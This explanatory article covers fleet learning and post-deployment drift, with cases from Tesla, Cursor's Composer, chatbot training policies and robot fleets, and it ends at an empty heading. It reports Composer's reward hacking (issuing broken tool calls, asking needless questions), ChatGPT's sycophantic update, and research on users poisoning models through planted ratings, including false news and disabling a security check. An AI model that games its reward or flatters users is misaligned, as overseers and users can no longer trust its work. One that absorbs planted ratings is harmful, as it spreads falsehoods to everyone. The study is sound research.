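# Fleet learning and post-deployment drift: how behaviour learned from a few users spreads to many AI systems

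## What is fleet learning, and what does it mean for a deployed system to drift?

Fleet learning means pooling experience from many deployed copies of an AI system to update what they all share. The fleet is all of those copies, such as every chat window running the same chatbot or every car running the same driving software. Suppose a few hundred users of a chatbot like answers that end with a proverb and give each one a thumbs-up. The company gathers the day's ratings, trains the chatbot on them overnight and sends the new version to everyone. The next morning, someone outside that group asks how to unblock a sink and gets good instructions that end with a proverb.

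Behavioural drift happens when a system starts to act differently after release and no one chose the change. For example, a chatbot has drifted if it starts quoting proverbs without anyone at the company deciding that it should.

Tesla was using the phrase "fleet learning" for its cars by 2015. *How Tesla is ushering in the age of the learning car* (Fehrenbacher, 2015) quotes its chief executive, Elon Musk, telling reporters that October: "When one car learns something, they all learn it." Tesla took data from cars that were using its automated steering, trained its algorithms on them, tested the result and put it into later software. Stanford CIS's *Musk Says Tesla’s New Autopilot Could Have Saved Driver* includes a blunt description of this arrangement by the law professor Bryant Walker Smith: "Tesla is actually using its customers as trainers." In November, Nextgov's *Tesla’s Self-Driving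 Car Gets Smarter* (2015) reported a driver's account of a car that kept trying to leave the interstate at exit ramps. The driver pulled the wheel back each time, and over some days the swerve shrank to a slight hesitation that needed no correction. This is one person's impression, and it can't show whether the improvement came from this driver's corrections, other drivers' corrections or something else in the software, but it gives a fair idea of what Tesla was promising.

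The idea has since spread beyond cars. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes up to 96 robots that pool their experience to improve one shared control program. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system with 16 robots. The software company Cursor trains its coding model on the reactions of the programmers who use it.

### The loop

Details differ from system to system, but the cycle has five steps.

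1. The developer releases a version of the system, and the copies in the fleet run it.
2. The copies record what happens in use: what people asked for, what they got, what they did next.
3. The developer turns those records into a feedback signal. This is anything users do that counts as evidence of a good or bad response, such as a rating, a correction, or keeping an edit.
4. The developer uses the signal to update whatever the copies share.
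5. The developer releases the updated version, and the next round of records comes from people using that one.

A copy usually learns nothing lasting from its current conversation. The learning happens centrally, between releases, so a user who presses thumbs-down will see no effect until the next version arrives. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that this wait can be as short as five hours at Cursor.

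Step three requires a lot of judgement. A programmer who keeps an edit may have liked it or may not have read it. Someone who stops replying to a chatbot may have got the answer or given up. The developer has to decide how to interpret this behaviour, and the system then learns from that interpretation.

### How an update changes a model

In most of these systems, step four changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines them as the strengths of the connections between nodes in the network. There is no separate weight for proverbs that an engineer could look up and set to zero. A checkpoint is a saved version of the weights that a developer can release, or restore later if its successor goes wrong.

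Developers have a few standard ways to adjust a model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on examples of good responses so that it becomes more likely to produce similar ones. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, each response gets a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In preference tuning, people or another model choose between two responses to the same request, and training makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. Developers can use user feedback in any of these methods. A conversation with a thumbs-up can become a fine-tuning example or a source of reward, and a user's choice between two drafts is already a comparison that preference tuning can use.

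The reward usually combines several signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the response among the signals OpenAI uses, and explains that their relative weighting shapes the model's behaviour. The post concerns an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that caused the model to flatter users and encourage their doubts and anger. The company had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked fine alone, had together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

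Changing how much quality and user ratings count towards a reward can change which answers training favours. In a made-up example, a frank answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If quality makes up 90% of the reward and ratings the other 10%, the frank answer wins by 0.76 to 0.63. If quality makes up 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64. Training then pushes towards flattery, even though quality still counts for more than ratings.

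A model can also raise its score without doing what the score was supposed to encourage, which researchers call reward hacking. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a model that splits code into needlessly small functions because a measure of complexity rewards it. The proverbs are a mild borderline case. They count as reward hacking if the thumbs-up is supposed to measure how useful an answer is, since a proverb doesn't help anyone unblock a sink, but if it is supposed to measure what people enjoy, the training worked as intended.

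Cursor's model is also an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as reading files and running commands, as well as by writing replies. Feedback can therefore teach it bad habits in how it acts, such as skipping tests or deleting files, which can do more harm than a chatbot's tiresome replies.

Before a full release, developers often run an A/B test, in which they give a small share of users the new version and compare their responses with those of users who keep the old one. OpenAI looks at ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These tests are good at catching updates that people dislike, but poor at catching a habit that the model learned because people liked it.

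### Drift in the world, in a conversation and in the model

Engineers used the word "drift" long before chatbots, mostly for changes in the data a model encounters rather than in the model itself. *What is Model Drift?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, defines model drift as a loss of performance because real-world data have moved away from the data the model learned from. Its example is a fraud detector trained before the pandemic, which might do badly afterwards because people now shop differently. A clearer name for this is data drift, and the usual remedy is to retrain on fresh data, which is one reason developers want a learning loop.

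"Drift" can also describe a change within a single conversation. The AI company Anthropic has reported on research into models that drift from their usual role of helpful assistant towards some other character during a conversation. The researchers could observe this drift in the model's internal activity and limit it. Here too the weights don't change, so a new conversation starts from the usual role.

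A deployed system's behaviour has drifted only if someone has changed the model, or something it reads, and its behaviour has shifted in a way they did not choose. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, the computer scientist Jerry Kaplan (2026) uses a closely related term, disposition drift, for any change in a model's disposition, meaning its stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting correction. Kaplan warns that a model that passed its safety tests on release day may be a different model a month later, because providers update models under unchanged names, businesses fine-tune them for special tasks, and models are increasingly trained on their own filtered outputs.

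Even within this sense, usage of "drift" is not settled. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), which covers fairness audits of models that organisations rent from a provider, distinguishes version drift, where the provider keeps the same model but changes how it delivers it, from product drift, where the provider replaces or removes the model. Fleet learning can blur this distinction because each round changes the model's weights slightly while its name stays the same. Both kinds of drift cause much the same problem for the customer, since nothing in an old audit result shows that it is out of date.

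One definition comes with a number attached. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for running language models safely, measures drift between two consecutive versions as

D = Pr[g(x) ≠ h(x)]

where x is a request drawn from a test set, g(x) is the type of outcome the old version chose (answer, abstain, pass to a human, authorise an action) and h(x) is the new version's choice. If 30 requests in 1,000 get a different type of outcome, D is 0.03. A value above zero need not be bad, because the update may have fixed something; it marks the requests that somebody should look at.

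*RADE* acknowledges that the measure misses changes in the content of an answer if the type of outcome stays the same. The chatbot with the proverbs answers everything it answered before, so its D is zero. The framework also recommends scoring answers for correctness, but that check would miss the proverbs too, because the plumbing advice is still correct.

Small differences between two versions of a model may also be noise. Kaplan cites a comparison by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who found large changes on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two earlier OpenAI models. They also found that when a single version was asked the same thing again, its answer differed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in the other.

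### What the copies share

A habit can spread from one user's conversations to another's only through something the copies share, most obviously their weights. Once the new checkpoint is released, every copy that runs it has the habit, including copies whose users never rated anything. Because the same weights serve every task, an update prompted by one task can, as Kaplan points out, change behaviour on any other.

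Copies can also share text. Shared memory consists of stored notes, rules or skills that several copies read, and it changes behaviour without changing the weights. A system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation, works the same way and can be changed quickly. When OpenAI saw the effects of its April 2025 update, it changed the system prompt late on the Sunday night to reduce them. The rollback, meaning the return of the whole service to the earlier version, began on the Monday and took about a day. OpenAI's staff wrote that prompt themselves, but the risk is less visible when agents write the notes. An agent working for one team might store the note "skip the slow tests before a release", and a copy working for another team might read it as general advice.

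Saved training data are the slowest route and perhaps the most persistent. Developers often train new models partly on text that older models wrote, so a habit can continue after the checkpoint that had it is gone. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own rewards for a playful personality led to an odd fondness for mentioning goblins, which left many traces in a later model's fine-tuning data. The same could happen with the proverbs if, half a year after the company withdraws the checkpoint, an engineer who has forgotten about it builds the next model's training set from a store of highly rated conversations that includes its replies.

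Personalisation uses none of these routes as long as what the system learns about a user affects only that user. If a chatbot stores the fact that one user likes proverbs and consults it only in that user's account, its replies to the stranger with the sink don't change. Nest's learning thermostat, which Fehrenbacher compared with Tesla's cars, similarly adapts to the habits of its own household. But Nest also used what it learned from homes to help design its next devices. A chatbot user's preference is likewise no longer confined to their account once the developer pools the conversations it shaped.

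### Quirks, minority preferences and manipulation

The habit has been harmless so far, but three different things can spread this way, and it matters which one a developer is seeing.

The proverbs are an innocent quirk. The users who rewarded them meant nothing by it, and the worst result is mild annoyance.

Blind users who rely on screen readers might give a thumbs-down to answers laid out as tables, because the software reads tables badly. Their feedback is right, and a good system would stop giving them tables, but it should not stop giving tables to everybody. If it did, the error would be in the scope of the lesson, meaning the users and situations in which the learned behaviour is supposed to apply. Bengio and colleagues use the term pluralistic alignment for attempts to represent and balance the preferences of different groups, which is hard when a single set of weights learns from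 a single pool of ratings.

In another case, a seller of vitamin pills pays people to press thumbs-up whenever the chatbot recommends the brand. This is deliberate manipulation. The seller wants the ratings to change the answers that strangers get, an effect the blind users would rather avoid.

The pooled data contains only ratings, not the reasons for them, so the training step treats a paid thumbs-up like any other. The developer could discard unusual ratings, and that might well stop the pill seller. But it would probably remove the screen-reader users' ratings too, since those are unusual and also come from a small group of people who agree with one another.

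## Which deployed systems learn from their users, and how fast?

At least one coding agent learns from its paying customers several times a day. Chatbots also learn from their users, but their makers don't publish the schedules. Robots have learned from one another within a working day in company trials.

### A coding agent that changes every few hours

Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on live use, a method that Jackson and colleagues at Cursor call "real-time RL" (reinforcement learning). They first tried the method on Tab, Cursor's autocomplete tool.

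In each cycle, Cursor's editor records how programmers respond to Composer's work. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from these sessions, converts the users' responses into rewards, and uses the rewards to adjust all of Composer's weights. It then checks the new version for unexpected declines by running several suites of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench. If the results show no serious decline, Cursor releases the new version to users. The whole process takes about five hours.

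Jackson and colleagues update Cursor's model quickly so that the data they train on comes from the current model, or nearly so, which researchers call on-policy training. If Cursor waited a month, it would be adjusting today's model using responses to last month's. The team expects that older data would make training harder and would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even fresh data is noisy, since a programmer may delete a good edit because the plan changed, so each update needs a very large batch.

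Cursor measured the effect with A/B tests on Composer 1.5. Edits that stayed in the user's code went up by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages went down by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting rates, so it is hard to tell how much a programmer would notice. The first two measures are close to the signals that the loop trains on, so gains on them are weaker evidence of better code than gains on an independent measure would be. The figures also describe an older model, and Cursor has since moved on to Composer 2.5.

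### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer twice learned to improve its reward without improving its work.

The first case involved tool calls, the instructions an agent issues to read a file or run a command. Sometimes a call is malformed and can't run. Cursor originally left these examples out of the training data, so a broken call could never earn a bad score. Composer began to issue broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor hadn't rewarded broken calls, but training made ordinary failed attempts less likely, so other outputs, including broken calls, became more likely. Cursor solved the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

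The second case, in which Composer asked too many clarifying questions, was harder to spot because asking is often good, and Cursor wants Composer to do it when a request is ambiguous. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't lose anything on code it didn't write. Suppose, for illustration, that a good edit scores 1, a bad edit scores −1 and a clarifying question scores 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being good is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so asking a question scores better. But nothing in the reward discouraged asking too often. Composer asked more and edited less, and Jackson and colleagues write that the rate of edits would have fallen steeply if they hadn't intervened. They noticed the decline in their monitoring and changed the reward.

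Both of Composer's habits came from the way Cursor turned people's responses into scores, not from anything users taught it, but such habits reach users in the same checkpoint as those that users did teach. The tests before release also seem not to have stopped the needless questions, since monitoring over time revealed them. This isn't very surprising, because a model that asks too many questions can still pass every coding test. In its announcement of Composer 2.5, Cursor acknowledges that existing benchmarks are poor at capturing communication style and how much effort a model puts into a task.

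### What chatbot companies do with conversations and ratings

Chatbot companies publish much less about how their systems learn from users. Their privacy pages mostly cover whose conversations can be used for training, and leave out what those conversations change in the model.

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI improves ChatGPT by training it further on people's conversations unless they opt out. The same default applies to individuals who use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Users can also open a Temporary Chat, which OpenAI does not use for training. If someone who has opted out rates a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. OpenAI trains on business customers' data only if they opt in.

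According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company uses individual users' chats and coding sessions to improve its chatbot, Claude, if they give permission. It may also use conversations that its safety systems flag, including to train models for its safeguards team. When a user rates a reply, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, separates it from the user's identity, and may use it to train models. It does not train on Incognito chats, even if the user has otherwise agreed to training.

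Google uses people's chats with its Gemini chatbot for training if a setting called Keep Activity is on, according to a clause of its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) reproduced by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company policies. While the setting is on, Google uses chats and shared files to improve its services, including by training AI models with the help of human reviewers. If a user turns it off, Google doesn't use future chats for training unless the user sends feedback.

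At OpenAI and Google, rating a reply can make a conversation available for training even if the user has opted out. Someone who presses thumbs-down on a bad answer about a rash may be handing over the whole conversation. This also affects whose habits the model can pick up. Among people who have opted out, only those who rate replies contribute anything, and they may not be typical of the rest. Businesses are also largely missing from OpenAI's training pool.

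Much of this language describes what the companies may do. It doesn't show that any particular thumbs-up has changed a model's weights, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives a timetable on these pages. Ratings can affect a model's behaviour, as they did in the ChatGPT update of April 2025. Systems can also learn from users without ratings. Amazon's Alexa, for example, has learned from how customers rephrase requests that it got wrong.

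### Two fleets of robots

Robots can share what they learn through the same kind of loop, but so far the best-documented examples are supervised trials. Two of the largest, both from 2026, used robots made by the Chinese company AgiBot. AgiBot staff worked on both trials, so the two are not independent evidence.

Wang and colleagues ran one control program on 16 two-armed robots and set them eight tasks. Four involved restocking groceries, such as returning a misplaced item to its shelf or opening a freezer to fill it. The others were brewing tea, making fruit juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes into a box, most of which took three to five minutes. The program had already trained on about 650 hours of stored data, including human demonstrations and failed attempts. The robots then practised for four hours and produced about 60 robot-hours of new experience. Each attempt received a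 reward of 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. When a robot had trouble, an operator could take over, and the operator's movements went into the same pool of data as the robot's own.

A central system trained on a roughly even mix of stored and new data and sent the robots a new version of their program every 50 training steps. In a longer run, it typically took 41 seconds for a finished attempt to become available for training and 38 seconds for a new version to reach a robot, which loaded it between attempts. One robot's mistake with a teapot could therefore start to affect the other 15 robots during the same shift.

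Wang and colleagues report an average success rate of 95%, but this figure combines two measures. For the grocery tasks, it is the share of attempts that succeeded. For the long tasks, it is the average score per step, with half a point for a step that needed a second try. A robot that completed five of six steps on the first try and then failed to pour the tea would score 83%, even though it had failed the task.

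Fleet learning also accounted for only seven of the 19 percentage points gained over the simplest method, a program that only imitated human demonstrations and scored 76%. Reinforcement learning on the stored data had already raised the score to 88% before the four hours of shared practice began. Most of the gain from shared practice came on the long tasks, where the average rose from 79% to 91%.

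*Learning from Fleet Experience* describes Collective Experience Learning, a method that needs less skilled help once it is running. People first trained the robots through demonstrations and corrections. After that, the operators only marked each attempt as a success or a failure, reset the scene and watched for danger.

The training system imitated successful attempts and used failed ones only to decide which parts of the successful ones to train on most. If a robot failed to get the lid onto a phone box, for example, the system took up to three seconds of recording from just before the failure and searched the fleet's successful attempts for the ten stretches that best matched it in camera images and joint positions. It then trained on those stretches more often. With 16 robots, turning off this search reduced the success rate for packing a phone from 86.7% to 64.2%.

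The team trained a separate program for each of five tasks and tested each one 120 times, on two robots that had not helped collect the data. With the largest fleet used for each task, success rates ranged from 93.3% for assembling a stool to 99.2% for arranging flowers. Only the phone-packing task involved all 96 robots, and its success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. Six people doing the same job by remote control succeeded 75% of the time.

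More frequent updates didn't always improve the robots' performance. The 16-robot version of the phone task reached 86.7% when the robots received a new program every 500 training steps, 80.0% with updates every 1,500 steps and 75.0% with updates every 100. With 120 tests of each, the difference between 500 and 1,500 could easily be chance, but the drop at 100 is less likely to be. The suggested explanation is that very frequent updates leave the robots too little time to gather experience with any one version.

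### What one robot can change for the rest

In the 96-robot project, one robot's experience also made other robots worse. During the earlier stage, in which people corrected the robots' movements, the team tried learning from a single robot and a single operator. On the two test robots, success at assembling a stool fell from 63.3% to 1.7%, and success at charging a phone fell from 15.8% to 0.8%. When four robots contributed corrections, the rates instead rose to 80.0% and 59.2%.

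*Learning from Fleet Experience* suggests that the program may have fitted itself too closely to one robot's surroundings and one person's way of working. Even robots of the same model differ slightly in hardware and calibration, so a movement that lines up a screw on one robot may miss the hole on another. Corrections made on one robot can still help others. In flower arranging, they raised the test robots' success rate from 35.8% to 85.8%.

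Small fleets also performed worse after learning from their own successes. On the phone-packing task, learning reduced the success rate from 79.2% to 50.8% with four robots and to 70.8% with eight. Only fleets of 16 or more improved on the starting program. Each robot practised for the same length of time, so bigger fleets also produced more data, and the experiment can't separate the benefit of more robots from that of more practice.

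All of this happened outside people's homes. The 96 robots worked at a single site in runs of seven or eight hours, with operators on hand. Wang and colleagues also had people standing by to intervene, and acknowledge that their method does not explicitly account for safety. In a household, nobody would have a written standard for what counts as a folded shirt. One owner might press "success" for a fold that another would redo, and the fleet would learn from both owners' judgements.

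The systems differ most in what happens between learning something and releasing it:

| System | Who supplies the signal | What changes | How often | Check before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer | Programmers, through their responses to its work | All the model's weights | As often as every five hours | Test suites, including CursorBench |
| ChatGPT | Individuals who haven't opted out, and people who rate replies | The model's weights | No published timetable | A/B tests, among other checks |
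| 16-robot fleet | Operators who step in, plus a success or failure label | The part of the program that generates movements | Every 50 training steps | None described |
| 96-robot fleet | Operators who label each attempt | The control program for one task | Every 500 training steps | None described for each update; the team tested the final version on two other robots |

The missing checks are easier to accept in a trial than in a product. A bad update at a test site can spoil an afternoon's work, and someone is there to stop the robot. A company that updated kitchen robots on the same schedule would be sending untested changes to machines that handle knives and boiling water.

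### The case for learning in deployment

The most basic reason developers want these loops is that they can't build a realistic simulation of their users. Jackson and colleagues point out that it is fairly easy to simulate the computer on which a coding agent works, but much harder to simulate the person giving the instructions. A developer can train another model to play the user, but any mistakes in how that model imitates users become mistakes in the training. Learning from live use avoids this problem because the users are real.

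In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano explains that training environments must resemble a user's machine as closely as possible, partly because the model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulated one. If it behaves differently in simulation, the developer is training and testing behaviour that users may never see.

A second reason is that some failures appear only in the field. In its own account of Wang and colleagues' system, AgiBot imagines a kitchen robot that trained in a laboratory and then arrives in a home where the counter is a little higher, the fruit is a different shape and the cocktail shaker is transparent. No one can collect every such combination in advance, but a large fleet will keep running into them. It will also record failed attempts and recoveries, which polished demonstrations leave out.

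Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed go further in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Their "big world hypothesis" holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent has learned is an approximation that needs constant updating. If they are right, a model that stops learning at release immediately starts to go out of date. This is a good argument for learning after release, but it doesn't settle whether the copies should pool everything they learn, because some of it, such as the height of one family's counter, is of no use to other families.

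The third argument is that users expose cheating. In a simulation, a model that finds a loophole gets a higher score, and there may be no other sign of a problem. Real programmers have work to finish and get annoyed when the model cheats instead of helping. Jackson and colleagues therefore treat each attempted reward hack as a kind of bug report. They accept that live training gives a model more loopholes to find, because every stage from data collection to scoring can contain one, but they think it is harder for the model to exploit them unnoticed.

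That works well for broken tool calls, which are obviously useless to the user. Like an A/B test, it works less well for habits that people enjoy, and it misses problems they haven't noticed. Jackson and colleagues argue that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. That condition is hard to meet, because a programmer can't object to a flaw that hasn't shown itself yet. Cursor usually gets its feedback within an hour of an edit, so a bug that surfaces three weeks later comes too late to affect the reward for that edit.

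Jackson and colleagues expect users to respond less often as agents take on longer jobs, perhaps once every few hours. Each response should be more informative, because users will be judging a finished piece of work rather than a single edit. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which might keep one company's coding habits from spreading to another.

Learning from deployment may also improve safety. In a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, host Dwarkesh Patel argued that aeroplanes and Linux became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them, and he saw no obvious reason why advanced AI should be different. The comparison supports releasing systems gradually and learning from what goes wrong. It is a weaker argument for automatic updates, because an aircraft engineer studies a crash and decides what to change,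 whereas a learning loop can change a model's behaviour without anyone choosing the result.

Patel's guest was Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI whose later company, SSI, aims to build a safe superintelligence. Sutskever thinks such a company would release "a superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who doesn't know much yet and goes out to learn to be a programmer or a doctor, rather than the finished mind people imagine, which can already do every job. He points out that human beings rely on continual learning too. Deployment would then include a period of trial and error.

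Patel suggested that if copies of one model learned different jobs across the economy and then merged what they had learned, which human workers can't do, the result might amount to a superintelligence even if the model never improved its own software. Sutskever didn't address the merging directly, but replied that wide deployment of fast learners would probably bring rapid economic growth, and that it was hard to know how rapid. Neither of them discussed what would happen to bad lessons. If the copy working as a programmer learned to skip a slow check, merging might pass that habit to the copy working as a doctor.

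## How few users does it take to change a model that everyone uses?

In experiments, a few hundred planted ratings have changed which answers a model favours. On a subject that hardly anyone else rates, a few keen users might do the same without trying. This casts doubt on the common assurance that when a developer combines the ratings of many users, the rest will outweigh any one who is biased or malicious. Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025) set out this assurance in *LLM Hypnosis* before testing it.

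The assurance is sound when many people rate the same thing, though people don't all rate the same things. If 10,000 people rate answers about boiling an egg, and 20 of them reward only answers that promote a certain brand of saucepan, the other 9,980 will easily outvote them. Honest mistakes also tend to point in different directions and cancel out.

### A tiny share overall, a large share locally

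Suppose a chatbot company collects 1,000,000 ratings in a month, and 300 of them concern accordion repair. Three enthusiasts gave 240 of those 300. That is 80 each, or fewer than three a day. Their share of all the ratings is 0.024%, but their share of the ratings about accordions is 80%. The two figures are related by a simple product:

overall share = share within the topic × the topic's share of all ratings

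0.00024 = 0.8 × 0.0003

The assurance is based on the trio's overall share of the ratings, but what the model learns about accordions depends mostly on their local share. The other 999,700 ratings are about recipes, tax returns and so on, and few of them affect the model's answers about bellows. If the company collects another million ratings on other subjects, the trio's overall share halves, but their local share stays at 80%. Only ratings from other people who repair accordions would lower it.

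A real model uses the same weights for every topic, so a million ratings that reward accuracy may make it less likely to learn false claims about accordions. The enthusiasts may also be right, since they probably know the most about the subject. A limit on each user's influence would help against someone who submits thousands of ratings, but 80 a month might well fall below it.

A few real votes can also have a large effect. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by having visitors compare answers from two of them and vote for the better one. Removing two of 57,477 votes swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In both votes, the model originally in second place had lost to one ranked below fortieth.

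The top two models were nearly tied, and the researchers searched for the most influential votes to remove. Removing two votes at random would almost certainly not have changed the leader. The result also concerns a leaderboard rather than a model update. But Chatbot Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that gives each competitor a score and predicts winners from the differences between scores, and developers use the same formula to turn people's choices into a reward for training. If two styles of answer are almost equally popular, a few odd votes could presumably decide which one earns the higher reward. Better data can help. On MT-bench, a smaller comparison with expert judges and carefully written questions, changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

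### Pooling can override a majority

Pooling people's votes may not give most of them what they want, even if everyone votes honestly and equally often. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that standard preference learning, which fits Bradley–Terry scores to everyone's comparisons, ranks responses in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count. With three options, the Borda count gives two points for a voter's first choice, one for the second and none for the last.

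Suppose 60% of users rank three styles of answer in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Style | Points from the 60% | Points from the 40% | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

B wins, although most users put A first. Adding up the comparisons gives the same scores. 60% of users prefer A to B and 60% prefer A to C, so A scores 1.2. Only 40% prefer B to A, but everyone prefers B to C, so B scores 1.4. Without C, which is nobody's favourite, A would win by 60 to 40.

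B might be a decent compromise, since nobody puts it last, whereas 40% of users put A last. But the result will surprise a developer who thinks of preference tuning as majority rule.

The proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons between pairs chosen uniformly at random. In a real product, people can only compare the responses they see. If the chatbot rarely produces C, most comparisons will be between A and B, and A should win. So the model's existing behaviour can affect whose preferences prevail.

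Pooling feedback can also fail a minority with strong preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. As an invented example, suppose the information is worth ten points to each of the 20% who need it and wastes everyone else's time, a loss of one point each. The average benefit is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 points, so the chatbot should mention the grant, yet 80% of users vote against it. Votes record which answer people prefer, but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no fixed method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons, however many it has.

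The Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. If all of A's supporters pretend to prefer C to B, B's score drops to 0.8, C's rises to 1.0 and A wins with 1.2. A would win even if just over a third of them did this.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) showed that under one published method for combining diverse preferences, a single dishonest rater can make the outcome almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, the rater disagrees with everyone else and exaggerates a preference about a feature of the answers that nobody, including the rater, actually cares about.

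They also proved that, with k raters, any method that makes honesty every rater's best policy can, in the worst case, achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible average benefit, or a tenth with ten raters. These results show that having many raters does not by itself guarantee robustness. But they describe worst cases in a simplified mathematical setting, so they don't show that ordinary products are this fragile.

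### What one user can do with ratings alone

Hilel and colleagues tested the assurance on an actual language model. Their imagined attacker is an ordinary user, who can send messages and press thumbs-up or thumbs-down but can't write the model's answers or edit its training data. Because users can only rate what the model has produced, the attacker has the model pick at random between a harmless statement and a false one, and gives a thumbs-up to the false one.

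The experiments used a preference-tuning method called KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization), which learns from single ratings and doesn't need pairs of answers. For each rated answer, it calculates a loss, which training tries to reduce:

loss = 1 − σ(f × β × (r − z))

Here f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and r is the logarithm of the ratio between the new version's probability of giving this answer and the old version's. The baseline z measures how far the model's answers to that request have shifted overall. β is a setting (0.1 in these experiments), and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

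Before training, r and z are both zero, so the loss is 0.5. If training makes an answer with a thumbs-up ten times as likely, r rises to about 2.3 while z stays near zero, and the loss falls to about 0.44. The same change to an answer with a thumbs-down would raise the loss to about 0.56. The formula doesn't take into account who gave the rating or whether the answer is true. Each rating adds one term to the average, so someone who submits 200 ratings is counted 200 times.

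The team began with an invented jungle animal called a wag. They trained Zephyr-7B, a model with seven billion weights, on 2,000 rated answers, of which 10% were planted and the rest came from a public dataset. They then tested it on questions with two possible answers and checked which answer it gave the higher probability. Before training, it gave the planted answer the higher probability 5% of the time. After training, the figure was 51%, or 65% if the attacker's messages had also included the kind of question the attack targeted. When the researchers dropped the restriction against writing the planted answers themselves, the figure reached 97%.

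As in the accordion problem, the user's ten per cent share of the ratings mattered less than what the other 1,800 were about. None of those concerned wags, so they did almost nothing to make the model less likely to treat wags as real.

An experiment with false financial news was a better test of dilution. The researchers planted four made-up stories, including a 9% one-day fall in the American stock market, and varied the amounts of planted and ordinary feedback. They repeated the training 240 times for each combination.

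| Ordinary ratings | No planted ratings | 1,000 planted ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 27% | 85% |
| 10,000 | 32% | 73% |

The percentages show how often the model favoured the false story. Using five times as much ordinary feedback cut the planted share of the data from a third to 9%, but the model favoured the false stories only 12 percentage points less often. Its scores on a short general-knowledge test stayed around 60% throughout, so a developer who looked only at that test would not have noticed a problem.

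The team also taught the model to favour code that switches off a security check. The rate rose from at most 3% to 53%, but this took 2,000 planted ratings out of 5,000. A company would probably notice one customer submitting 2,000 ratings about the same line of code, though an attacker could spread them over many accounts.

### How far the result goes

The main weakness is the two-option test. A model with no preference would choose the planted answer about half the time, so 51% roughly matches indifference. That is still a big change from 5%, when the model strongly favoured the other answer. But a model that favours a statement over one alternative may not produce it unprompted.

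In a later workshop poster, *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Bhagwat and colleagues let the model answer in its own words. The rate for the invented animal fell from 65% to 11%, and the rate for the false news fell from a peak of 86.7% to 8%. An 8% rate of false answers would still be bad for a news service, but the effect is much weaker than the headline figures suggest.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar gap under DPO (direct preference optimisation), a method that trains on pairs of answers. With 10% of the pairs planted, two models learned to prefer the planted answer in nearly all of those pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to the answers they wrote to new requests. One possible reason is that DPO rewards a model for making the chosen answer likelier than the rejected one, even if the chosen answer remains rare. If one answer has a probability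 of 1 in 1,000 and the other 1 in 100,000, the model prefers the first when the two are compared but rarely writes it.

The ordinary feedback may also have done little to counteract the false story. It came from a dataset that Zephyr's developers had already used to train the model, and Hilel and colleagues chose it because it should barely change the model's behaviour. New ratings from real users might counteract a false story more strongly, particularly if some of them had read the news. The 2025 experiments also tested only one small model and one training method, in a simulated pipeline with no spam filters or account limits. The researchers acknowledge that companies may already filter out this kind of feedback.

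Some of these gaps have since narrowed. According to the abstract of the 2026 version of *LLM Hypnosis*, the effect appears under DPO as well as KTO. The poster also reports that GPT-5, a much larger model, gave the planted answer to the attacker's message 43% of the time, compared with 68% for Zephyr. So a larger model will also produce answers for an attacker to upvote. These results don't show whether training on those upvotes would change the larger model as easily, and nobody outside OpenAI can run that experiment on ChatGPT.

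### Counting examples instead of percentages

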